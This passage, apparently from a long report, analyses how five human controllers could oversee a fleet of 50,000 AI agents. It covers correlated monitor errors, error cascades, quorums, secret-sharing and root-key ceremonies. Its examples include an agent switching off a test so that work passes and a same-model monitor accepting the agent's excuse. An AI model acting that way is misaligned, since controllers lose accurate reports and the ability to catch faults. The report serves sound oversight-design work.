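The controllers could try to compensate for an unreliable overseer by adding a second, but this works well only if the two make different mistakes. In the fleet, a monitor built on the same model as the agents might accept an agent's excuse for switching off a test for the same reason the agent believed it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two overseers wrongly accept shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

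p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Suppose two overseers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 9.8% would. Replacing one overseer with a less similar model might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share that gets past both to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the share is 9.5% even at that lower correlation, which is only slightly better than with the original pair.

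Gorbett and colleagues found something close to this when they compared 15 models from five families. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that got past both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another set, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A controller choosing a second overseer should therefore consider its accuracy before its family.

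Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one.

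Many of these questions are matters of judgement on which people also disagree, so the exact numbers may not hold for a coding fleet's work. But other tasks show the same pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A common developer or base model explains part of the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that those with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so almost every time. More accurate models also had more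 similar errors, even after accounting for developer and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. If this trend continues, overseers will become less independent as they become more accurate.

Diversity among models can still help. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, a bias controllers could reduce by choosing a judge unlike the agents it marks. They also found that strong models learned more from weak teachers that differed from them. But diversity cannot correct a false belief that all the models picked up from the same data, and the models still need to be accurate.

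Running more copies of one overseer is easier, but helps only modestly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), copies of GPT-5.4-mini oversaw the stronger GPT-5.4 on software tasks. Going from one copy to ten lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour from 7.1% to 4.7% at the strictest setting, and from 21.4% to 19.4% at the loosest. The method targets a rate that its users choose, so these figures may understate what ten copies could do if the aim were to catch everything.

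Correlation affects a chain differently from a panel. A panel protects the controllers if one member notices the problem, so shared mistakes hurt it. A chain fails if any link fails, so if each link's reliability is fixed, the chain fails less often when the links' failures coincide. Similarity between an overseer and the model directly above it harms a chain because it can make the overseer less reliable. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, warn of this in systems where supervisory agents watch other agents, and recommend using several separate sources of information and dividing authority among supervisors. Their argument is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it.

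Controllers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each overseer about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two overseers accept the same pair, they share an error. The five controllers could run this test on any subject, including ones they don't understand. However, the test misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other, and training a model to be consistent makes its remaining errors harder to find this way.

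### When checking is easier than doing

The main reply to these difficulties is that an overseer need not be as able as the models it oversees, because checking work can be easier than doing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take enormous effort, but anyone with a calculator can check them by multiplying. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap between doing and checking from a factual one, in which recognising a name on a list is easier than remembering it. Models show both gaps. The computational one is more useful to a controller because multiplication gives a conclusive check, whereas a model relying on recognition may accept a falsehood because it is familiar.

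But finding prime factors belongs to a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. Similarly, a programmer may find it easier to write secure software than to prove that someone else's is secure, because the proof has to rule out an attack through every possible input.

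Controllers do not have to accept arbitrary programs, though. They can reject any work that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler version. They can also have a critic look for flaws and then confirm what it finds, because confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. Critics helped the judges in this way in the work by Elasky and colleagues. This helps less when the critic finds nothing, since the work may be sound or the flaw may have been too subtle for the critic to find.

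*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models check answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. It used 15 models, all weaker than today's best, both to solve the problems and to check the solutions. Checkers were better at recognising correct answers to easy problems than to hard ones. Their ability to recognise wrong answers depended more on which model had written them, because strong models' errors were harder to detect than weak models' errors. This is bad for nested oversight, in which every checker is weaker than the model it checks.

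Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them too, but this depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, a stronger checker added little. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved along with solving. On hard problems, checking improved little until models passed a certain level of ability. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than a small model with 7 billion parameters, because neither helped much.

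The five controllers would therefore get the most from a trusted model if they designed the fleet's work to be checkable. They could require an agent that reports a bug to supply an input that triggers it, and an agent that claims to have fixed one to pass tests that it has no permission to change. The trusted model could then verify the work of a much stronger agent. Much of the fleet's work can't be checked this way. If an agent proposes a research programme for the coming year, the trusted model can check the proposal's arithmetic and references, but the only decisive way to test whether the programme is a good idea is to carry it out.

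## How errors spread through the system

Any checker, including a trusted model, will miss some of the fleet's mistakes. The harm from a mistake depends largely on how many agents rely on it and whether it began with one agent or with the controllers.

### One agent's mistake

An agent at the hypothetical company reads an old design document and writes in the fleet's shared notes that the payment service retries failed payments automatically, which it no longer does. A second agent reads the note and leaves retries out of the checkout code. A third writes a test based on the same note, and the code passes. A fourth repeats the claim in a help page. By the time the orchestrator assembles the release, an agent looking for confirmation would find the claim in four places. The five controllers read that the checkout is finished and tested, but some customers' payments fail because nothing retries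 them.

Every agent after the first acted sensibly on what it had read. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same steps in general terms. Agents treat each other's output as a premise, repetition reinforces it, and they store the unverified claim and use it again. Filtering the notes for relevance or recency would not help, because a false entry can be as relevant and recent as a true one, as *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out. That paper proposes checking whether an entry's source supports it. This check would catch an invented claim but not this one, since the old document does describe automatic retries.

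An error saved in memory can outlast the agent that wrote it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that errors spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories, and can reach agents that start work later. How soon anyone notices an error depends on the work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe that errors in software surface quickly because programs can check the output, whereas in long-term planning an early error compounds over every later step.

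In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar mistake through six programs for running teams of agents. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, then counted how many agents relied on the notice. In five of the six programs every agent did, even in some teams with a reviewer.

In their model, an agent that reads k colleagues who all hold a false claim adopts it in the next round with probability

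1 − (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>

where β is the chance that any one colleague passes it on. For teams in which everyone reads everyone, they estimated β at 0.37, so an agent with three mistaken colleagues has a 75% chance of joining them. If every agent reads k others, a new claim spreads when βk is greater than δ, the share of mistaken agents that drop the claim each round. The estimates of δ were all 2.5% or less, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves.

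Correction has a limit because δ cannot exceed 1. If each agent reads ten others and β is above 0.1, the claim spreads even if every agent drops it after one round. In a well-connected fleet, checking claims before agents share them therefore matters more than correcting the agents afterwards.

Passing work from one agent to the next can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucinations, the fluent but unsupported statements that language models produce, in chains of three agents, each refining the previous agent's answer. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual consistency and quality fell slightly. These results may differ from those of Xie and colleagues because the errors came from different sources. An agent can often detect that another agent's statement lacks support,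 but it has less reason to question a notice that looks official.

### A controller's mistake

The notice in that experiment looked official because Xie and colleagues had put it in the first agent's standing instructions. When they inserted a bare false claim into the agents' messages instead, it seldom reached the final result. Their experiment may therefore show more about mistaken instructions than about ordinary errors.

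Suppose one of the five controllers wants to clear out old test accounts and adds an instruction to the shared specification to delete any account unused for 90 days. Some accounts unused for that long belong to customers who run seasonal businesses. The instruction reaches all 50,000 agents at once, without having to spread from one to another. Sending every agent the controllers' exact words keeps their intent from getting lost through layers of delegation, but any mistake in the wording reaches every agent too.

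The usual checks do little to catch such an error. An agent that compares its work with a colleague's will find that the two match, and a monitor that judges agents against the specification will find that they followed it. A random sample would soon include some of the deletions, but to notice the error, the reviewer would have to question the instruction as well as check that the agent followed it.

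Agents sometimes resist false information even when all of them have received it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three members of a team of honest agents. When only one was misinformed, a debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among three copies of the model that never communicated. When two or three were misinformed, debate was often more accurate than the vote, by up to 24 percentage points. When the team decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points.

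These questions concerned common sense, general knowledge and morality, so the agents could draw on what they already knew. They would not already know which accounts belonged to seasonal customers. A warning also has a drawback when the error comes from a controller, because agents that readily doubt their instructions are harder to direct. The controllers could instead tell agents to report when what they find conflicts with an instruction, for example when an unused account has a paid subscription.

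### Errors with and without an orchestrator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralised agents debated with each other. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that checked the workers' results, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let workers talk to each other. The experiment used 260 configurations and six benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team could not score higher just by doing more reasoning.

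| Arrangement | Error amplification in the working record | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised team | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid team | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised team | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The two columns differ widely. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, so the final error rate was 1.18 times as high, rather than 17.2 times. For the centralised team, the ratio was 1.01. Kim and colleagues put the range for final errors at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

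Kim and colleagues define the larger figures as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They estimate it from the tokens in the working record, the text that agents produce on the way to an answer. An agent that follows a false lead and then recovers adds to this measure without getting the task wrong. The final error rate also could not have risen much, because the single agent already failed more than half the tasks. A team that failed every task would have had an error rate only 1.87 times the single agent's.

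Agents that never communicate have the highest amplification, which is odd because the definition refers to failures between agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to individual mistakes that go straight into the combined answer. They also found that amplification had no significant effect on success once they accounted for other features of the teams, and that coordination overhead explained more of the difference. The figure of 17.2 is therefore poor evidence that unsupervised agents are 17 times as dangerous.

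In the experiment, having an orchestrator to catch errors reduced failures to use information that the team had already established to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Letting the workers talk to each other as well raised the rate of misread messages and conflicting assignments from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Checking took many extra turns, however. Centralised teams used 27.7 turns per task, nearly four times as many as a single agent, and had to fit them into the same budget. They did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, but 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the last.

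On web browsing tasks, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This is encouraging for controllers who want a trusted but weaker model at the centre. But no team had more than nine agents, so the result may not hold for 50,000.

### A simple bound on amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on how much a team can amplify errors. Suppose that n agents each do one part of a job, that each gets its part wrong with probability p, and that one wrong part spoils the whole. The chance that every part is right is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the job fails with probability

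1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Amplification is the probability that at least one of n agents makes an error, divided by p, the failure rate of one agent. That probability cannot exceed np, the sum of the agents' separate failure rates, so amplification cannot exceed n.

Now add a hub, such as an orchestrator, that catches a share d of the errors before it combines the parts. An error survives only if an agent makes it and the hub misses it, which has probability p(1 − d). The job then fails with probability

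1 − (1 − p(1 − d))<sup>n</sup>

and amplification cannot exceed n(1 − d).

With 20 parts, a 2% error rate and no check, the job fails 33.2% of the time, an amplification of 16.6. A hub that catches 75% of errors lowers the failure rate to 9.5% and the amplification to 4.8. The two amplification figures are close to the 17.2 and 4.4 that Kim and colleagues measured, but only by coincidence, because the formula is about failed jobs and Kim and colleagues measured extra work. Banu warns against treating the measured figures as values for the formula.

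### What a fallible centre adds

The calculation so far assumes that the hub can miss workers' errors but makes none of its own. Suppose that in 5% of jobs it makes a mistake that ruins the whole job, such as giving all 20 agents the wrong specification. The job then succeeds only if the hub makes no such mistake and no worker's error goes uncaught, so the failure rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.905, or about 14%.

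| Arrangement | Chance that the job fails | Amplification | Average number of wrong parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 33.2% | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| Hub that catches 75% of errors | 9.5% | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Same hub, but it spoils 5% of jobs | 14.1% | 7.0 | 1.1 |

By the first measure, the fallible hub is still much better than none. It would have to spoil more than 26% of jobs before the company did better without it. But it produces nearly three times as many wrong parts as there would be without a hub (last column). Its mistakes are less frequent than the workers', but each one ruins 20 parts instead of one.

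The right measure depends on the work. If the parts belong to one program that fails unless all of them are right, the controllers should prefer the hub. If the parts are replies to 20 different customers, each useful by itself, the hub is worth having only if it spoils fewer than about 1.5% of jobs. Deleting customers' accounts is like the second case, because each wrong deletion does separate harm.

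Even if the hub caught every worker's error, the system would still fail 5% of the time because of the hub's own mistakes, so beyond a certain point it is better to check the hub than to make it check the workers harder. If testing each new specification on a few agents exposed four in five of the hub's mistakes, the system's failure rate would fall to 10.4% and the average number of wrong parts to 0.3. Requiring several controllers to agree is another possible safeguard. The five controllers are a hub of this kind, so the instructions they send to the whole fleet deserve far more checking than any single agent's work.

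Xie and colleagues observed both sides of the trade-off in two programs that route messages through a supervising agent. The outdated notice reached 9.7% of agents in one program and 15.9% in the other when it started with a worker, but it reached every agent in both programs when it started with the supervisor.

### When the assumptions fail

The exact figures depend on agents making errors independently, but the upper limits do not. Suppose the 20 agents are copies of one model and all make the same mistake at the same time, in 2% of cases. The job then fails 2% of the time instead of 33%, but each failure affects all 20 parts, and a hub that looks for disagreement would find none. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cautions that agents can converge on a false belief, so their agreement is not reliable evidence that they are right. Monitors built on the same model may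 share the flaw.

The other main assumption is that the hub catches the same share of errors whatever its workload. If the job grew from 20 parts to 40 and the busier hub caught only half the errors, the failure rate would go back up to 33%, the same as for the smaller job with no check. A company that keeps adding agents under one orchestrator could therefore lose the benefit of having it.

When agents read each other's work, their errors are also not independent, and small early differences may have large effects. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) argues that a memory an agent writes for itself ends up either nearly all right or nearly all wrong, depending on the first few steps, even if nobody is trying to corrupt it. If so, the average error rate across many teams could be low even when nearly everything in a few teams' memories is wrong.

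### Larger groups and unplanned hubs

Most experiments on false claims use a handful of agents, but there is evidence from larger groups about how conventions change. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the naming game described earlier with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. To make this practical, they had the simulated agents follow responses that Flint and colleagues had previously extracted from four language models, one for every possible short memory of past games.

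They then tested how many committed agents, which never change their choice, were needed to overturn a convention among 10,000 agents. In the network with the most unequal connections, the median was 3% (300 agents) if the committed agents were the best connected, 16% if their positions were random and 35% (3,500 agents) if they were the least connected. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networks than in groups where any agent could meet any other, so the thresholds from earlier experiments may overstate how stable large fleets are.

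An agent with a mistaken standing instruction resembles a committed agent, since talking to other agents won't change its position. If the comparison holds, a wrong instruction to a small share of well-connected orchestrators could change how a whole fleet works. In the earlier naming games, however, neither choice was wrong, and agents that can test a claim should be harder to sway.

Controllers also may not know which agents are the hubs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), 100 agents decided how strongly to connect with one another while they answered questions and debated. Agents of a type that was already prominent attracted more connections. In some set-ups these were the stronger models, and true evidence spread, but in others weaker models became central and the network amplified their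 hallucinations.

Agents may form a network even where their owner believes there is none. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated but shared more than 70,000 messages and files. They put extensive work into a problem that did not exist, because they held a false belief about how a test would score them. A chart of who reports to whom would not have shown those connections. To find the agents whose mistakes would spread furthest, the five controllers would have to check whose output the other agents actually read.

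## Dividing authority among the controllers

The order to delete unused accounts caused damage because one controller could change the shared specification alone. The company could prevent this by blocking any such change until several of the five controllers agree. How many should have to agree depends on whether the company worries more about bad orders getting through or good ones being blocked.

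Under simple majority voting, the option with more votes wins, so if only three of the five controllers turn up, two can decide for everyone. A quorum prevents this by fixing the number of controllers who must agree before a decision takes effect. (In parliaments, the word usually means the number who must be present.) An individual veto lets any controller block a decision. If a controller is absent and nobody objects, a decision can go ahead under the veto rule but not under a quorum of five.

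Groups with an even number of members also need a rule for ties. In AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been 5–5, and the outcome would have depended on the committee's rule for ties.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose that each of the five controllers has a 10% chance of being compromised, so that an attacker can use their approval at will. The attacker might have bribed them, threatened them or stolen their password. If a decision needs three approvals and the controllers' risks are independent, the attacker controls a quorum with probability

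10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.86%

The three terms cover three, four and five compromised controllers, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three controllers from five. A single controller with full authority would be compromised 10% of the time, so the quorum cuts the risk to less than a tenth of that.

If there is also a 5% chance that one cause compromises all five, such as a flaw in the software they use to approve orders, the risk rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. The table gives the results for every possible quorum. The last column assumes that each controller is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others.

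| Approvals needed | Quorum compromised, independent risks | With a 5% common cause | Blocked by absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

If the risks are independent, requiring four approvals instead of three makes a compromised quorum almost 20 times less likely. With the common cause, the same change lowers the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and absences block the group more than nine times as often. The company would gain more by halving the chance of the common cause to 2.5%, for instance by giving the controllers different devices and separate support staff. That would lower the risk with three approvals to 3.3%.

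Attackers can also use compromised controllers to withhold approval. When four must agree, any two can block a decision, which is dangerous if the decision is to stop the fleet. The company can therefore set different quorums for different decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse's design, for example, lets one person halt a training run but requires a supermajority to continue it.

### Splitting a key

If a quorum exists only in the company's rules, an administrator with the right password could still change the specification without one. To prevent this, the company could program the fleet to accept a new specification only if it is digitally signed with a secret key, and split that key among the controllers.

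*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even five controllers with a quorum of three would need ten locks, because for each of the ten possible pairs there must be a lock that neither member can open. Each controller would carry six keys.

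Shamir uses a curve instead of locks. For a quorum of three, the curve is a randomly chosen parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. Each controller gets a different point on it. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the secret, but two are not enough because infinitely many parabolas pass through them.

If the secret is 7 and the parabola is y = 7 + 2x + x<sup>2</sup>, the controllers' shares are its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three controllers can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. The first two alone can calculate only 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 = −15, and they need the third share to finish the sum. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, which leaves every possible secret equally likely to someone who has too few shares.

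If any three of the five shares are enough to recover the key, the company can lose two without losing the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. The company can also issue new shares of the same key from time to time, so that a thief cannot combine one share stolen this year with two stolen the next. Shamir suggests giving important people several shares, but if the head of the five held three, that person could again act alone.

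Shamir warns that giving everyone a veto can paralyse a group whose members distrust each other. He recommends choosing the quorum so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. A group of two cannot do this, because either both must agree or one can act alone.

In Shamir's scheme, the device that combines the shares briefly holds the complete key. Someone who tampered with the device could copy the key, or make it show the controllers one order while signing another. If the fleet's own agents maintained the device, the controllers' authority over the agents would depend on the agents themselves.

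### Condorcet's jury theorem

Controllers can be wrong even when nobody has compromised them. The classic argument that a group judges better than one person is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to majority votes between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the voters must also all have the same probability of being right, above one half, and must be right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

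If each controller is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. If each controller is right less than half the time, enlarging the group makes the majority less accurate. With five controllers who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

A higher quorum lets through fewer unsafe actions but blocks more safe ones. Suppose that the five controllers judge whether proposed actions are safe, and each is right 70% of the time about safe and unsafe actions alike. If three must approve, they let through 84% of the safe actions and 16% of the unsafe ones. If four must approve, they let through only 3% of the unsafe actions but reject nearly half of the safe ones. That may be acceptable for irreversible actions, but requiring four approvals for every action would block much of the fleet's useful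 work.

### When the controllers share their evidence

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. A secret ballot stops the controllers from influencing each other's votes, but common causes can still lead them to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such causes as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room. The five controllers would share most of these, such as the evidence in the daily summary and perhaps the advice of an AI adviser.

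Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that adding jurors who see the same evidence moves the majority's chance of being right toward the chance that the evidence is not misleading, rather than toward certainty. They think the model also fits many expert panels. In the table, each controller has a 70% chance of judging the evidence as an ideal observer would. The last column assumes that all the controllers read the same report, which would mislead even the ideal observer 10% of the time.

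| Controllers | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, one shared report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

When the report is misleading, adding controllers makes a wrong decision more likely. If an agent switches off a test and the summary truthfully states that all tests pass, a single controller would reach the wrong conclusion 70% of the time, while a majority of five would do so 84% of the time.

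Considering each report separately does not rescue the theorem when a report is misleading. Once the controllers have all read the report, their remaining errors may well be independent, but the theorem also requires them to be right about it more often than not, and a misleading report prevents that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

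An adviser that all five controllers consult has a similar effect. By the formula Kohli applied to AI judges, five controllers with errors as correlated as the judges' would be worth about two independent votes. Discussion does not remove the limit either, because Dietrich and List (2002), in an earlier draft, count the jury's discussion as part of the shared evidence.

The controllers could get closer to Condorcet's conditions by dividing up the evidence as well as the authority. One might read raw logs while another questioned the engineers and a third planted faults, each recording a judgement before hearing the others. But four controllers could then outvote the only one who saw the crucial log entry, so they would have to share what they found before the final vote.

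### Peer oversight

A vote can also leave no single controller able to prevent a bad decision. If three controllers vote by secret ballot and all approve something disastrous, changing any one vote would not have changed the outcome. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study how to design processes without this gap. They count a participant as responsible for a harm if, at some point beforehand, that participant had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A process has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible participants. With two-oversight, one rogue participant cannot cause harm alone, because someone else always has a chance to prevent it.

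In one example, there are three lakes, A, B and C, with a factory between each pair. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of its two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish there. The factories choose in turn. If the first uses A and the second uses C, the third, which lies between A and C, will kill fish whichever it chooses. The second could have used B, but the third might still have used A. None of the three had a guaranteed way to save the fish, so no one is responsible.

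If one company runs the last two factories, it can always save the fish, which gives one-oversight. No way of dividing these three factories among owners gives two-oversight.

Two-oversight becomes possible in a larger version, where there are two factories between each pair of lakes and the fish die only if a lake receives four loads. One AI agent, Pink, controls one factory between each pair of lakes, and another, Purple, controls the other three. Either agent can save the fish by putting one load in each lake, because the other can then add at most two to any lake, for a total of three. The fish therefore die only if both agents fail to use this strategy.

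Mohsen and Naumov give a general test based on counting mistakes. A mistake is a choice that brings harm closer when another choice would not have. Some division of control achieves k-oversight if, and only if, the process always starts at least k mistakes away from harm. To construct such a division, the designer gives one participant every decision made when harm is one mistake away, another every decision made when it is two mistakes away, and so on up to k. Each participant can then refuse to make the mistake that would bring harm closer. A computer can carry out the test and the construction in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the process.

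This result supports keeping the group small, since k participants are enough whenever k-oversight is possible. It also shows which processes new controllers cannot fix. If an agent can publish the company's customer list with one command, a single mistake can cause a disaster, and reassigning the password will not give two-oversight. The company has to change the process, for example by holding each publication until a second party releases it.

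Requiring all five controllers to approve an action would give five-oversight of harmful approvals, because any one of them could refuse. However, there would be a 41% chance that an action is blocked because a controller is absent, and the rule would not prevent harm caused by failing to act.

The theorems assume that the designer can list the harmful outcomes and that participants know what point the process has reached. Neither assumption is likely to be true of 50,000 agents working in parallel. Peer oversight guarantees an opportunity to prevent harm, but participants may not notice the harm coming or may not act to prevent it.

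### The internet's root key

Divided authority already protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that an address is genuine. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, and software around the world relies on the key at the top, called the root key signing key, to check the signatures. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, manages this key.

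IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the operator to keep the key signing key (KSK) in tamper-resistant devices in secure facilities. Three of seven Crypto Officers must supply their credentials to activate a device. The officers come from separate organisations and are not affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. The policy sets the same published PIN, 11223344, for every officer's smart card, so security does not depend on keeping the PIN secret.

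The officers cannot use the cards by themselves. The cards stay in a safe at the facility, and each officer holds the key to a deposit box. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists the other people who must attend. An administrator follows a written script, and an internal witness records every deviation from it. Two other employees open the safes, one of which contains the credentials and the other the devices. An outside auditor watches, and members of the public may apply to attend.

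IANA tries to have at least four officers at each ceremony in case one cannot serve. If each had an independent 10% chance of dropping out, scheduling four instead of three would lower the chance of having fewer than three from 27% to 5%.

A higher threshold protects the backups, which can be unlocked only when five of seven other people combine their shares of the key. If each holder had a 10% chance of being compromised, attackers would control at least three of the seven 2.6% of the time, but at least five only 0.02% of the time. If each instead had a 10% chance of being absent, absences would block a threshold of five 2.6% of the time and a threshold of three 0.02% of the time. The lower threshold suits routine signing, which has to happen on schedule and has many other safeguards, while the higher one suits a recovery that may never be necessary. According to IANA's *Trusted Community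 Representative Roles*, the holders of recovery shares must prove every year that they still have them.

The public can check much of this. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) covers the ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026, where the keys for the first quarter of 2027 were signed. The page contains the proposed script, the script as annotated on the day, footage from three audit cameras, the signing logs and a recording of the live broadcast. It also includes the signing computer's operating system, with a digital fingerprint that lets anyone confirm they have the same copy. IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the period ending in November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions.

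### Why a ceremony is easier than judging a fleet

The officers who guard the root key have an unusually well-defined job. IANA's policy allows the key to sign only one type of record, the list of keys for the root zone, apart from signatures that prove who holds the key. Everyone can read the script for a key ceremony in advance and check what happens against it. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days, which limits how long a bad one can do harm. The officers do not have to judge whether the internet is well run, and each normally attends only one or two ceremonies a year.

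The five controllers would have to make many decisions that have no predetermined correct answer. If each decision took three of them one minute, five people working eight hours could make at most 800 a day. The example fleet's irreversible actions alone came to 24,000. Requiring a quorum worsens the shortage of attention, because three people have to read what one could have read.

Threshold control prevents one compromised credential or one person's decision from being enough to use the key. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* calls this a narrow problem. Threshold control cannot ensure that an authorised act has only the intended effects. The root zone switched to a new key on 11 October 2026. In *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN was also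 assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems.

The company could still use ceremonies for its rarest and most consequential acts, such as replacing the model behind the fleet or changing the specification that every agent reads. Two more signatures on the order to delete unused accounts might have achieved little, since the wording looked sensible and all the signatories would have read the same text. A script that required someone to first run the order on a copy of the database and read through the accounts it would delete would have been more likely to reveal the seasonal businesses.

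## How controllers are captured or come to serve themselves

A quorum protects the company from one bad controller, but not from an influence that affects all five. Suppose the five must decide whether the fleet may deploy new code without waiting for review. The product teams would gain from the change and might lobby the controllers until they agree. A supplier that runs some of the agents might offer a controller a favour for keeping quiet about a fault. The controllers might also approve the change in good faith, because everything they know about its risk comes from the fleet. One controller might want the fleet to run unreviewed for private reasons. These four problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

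### Capture by an interest group

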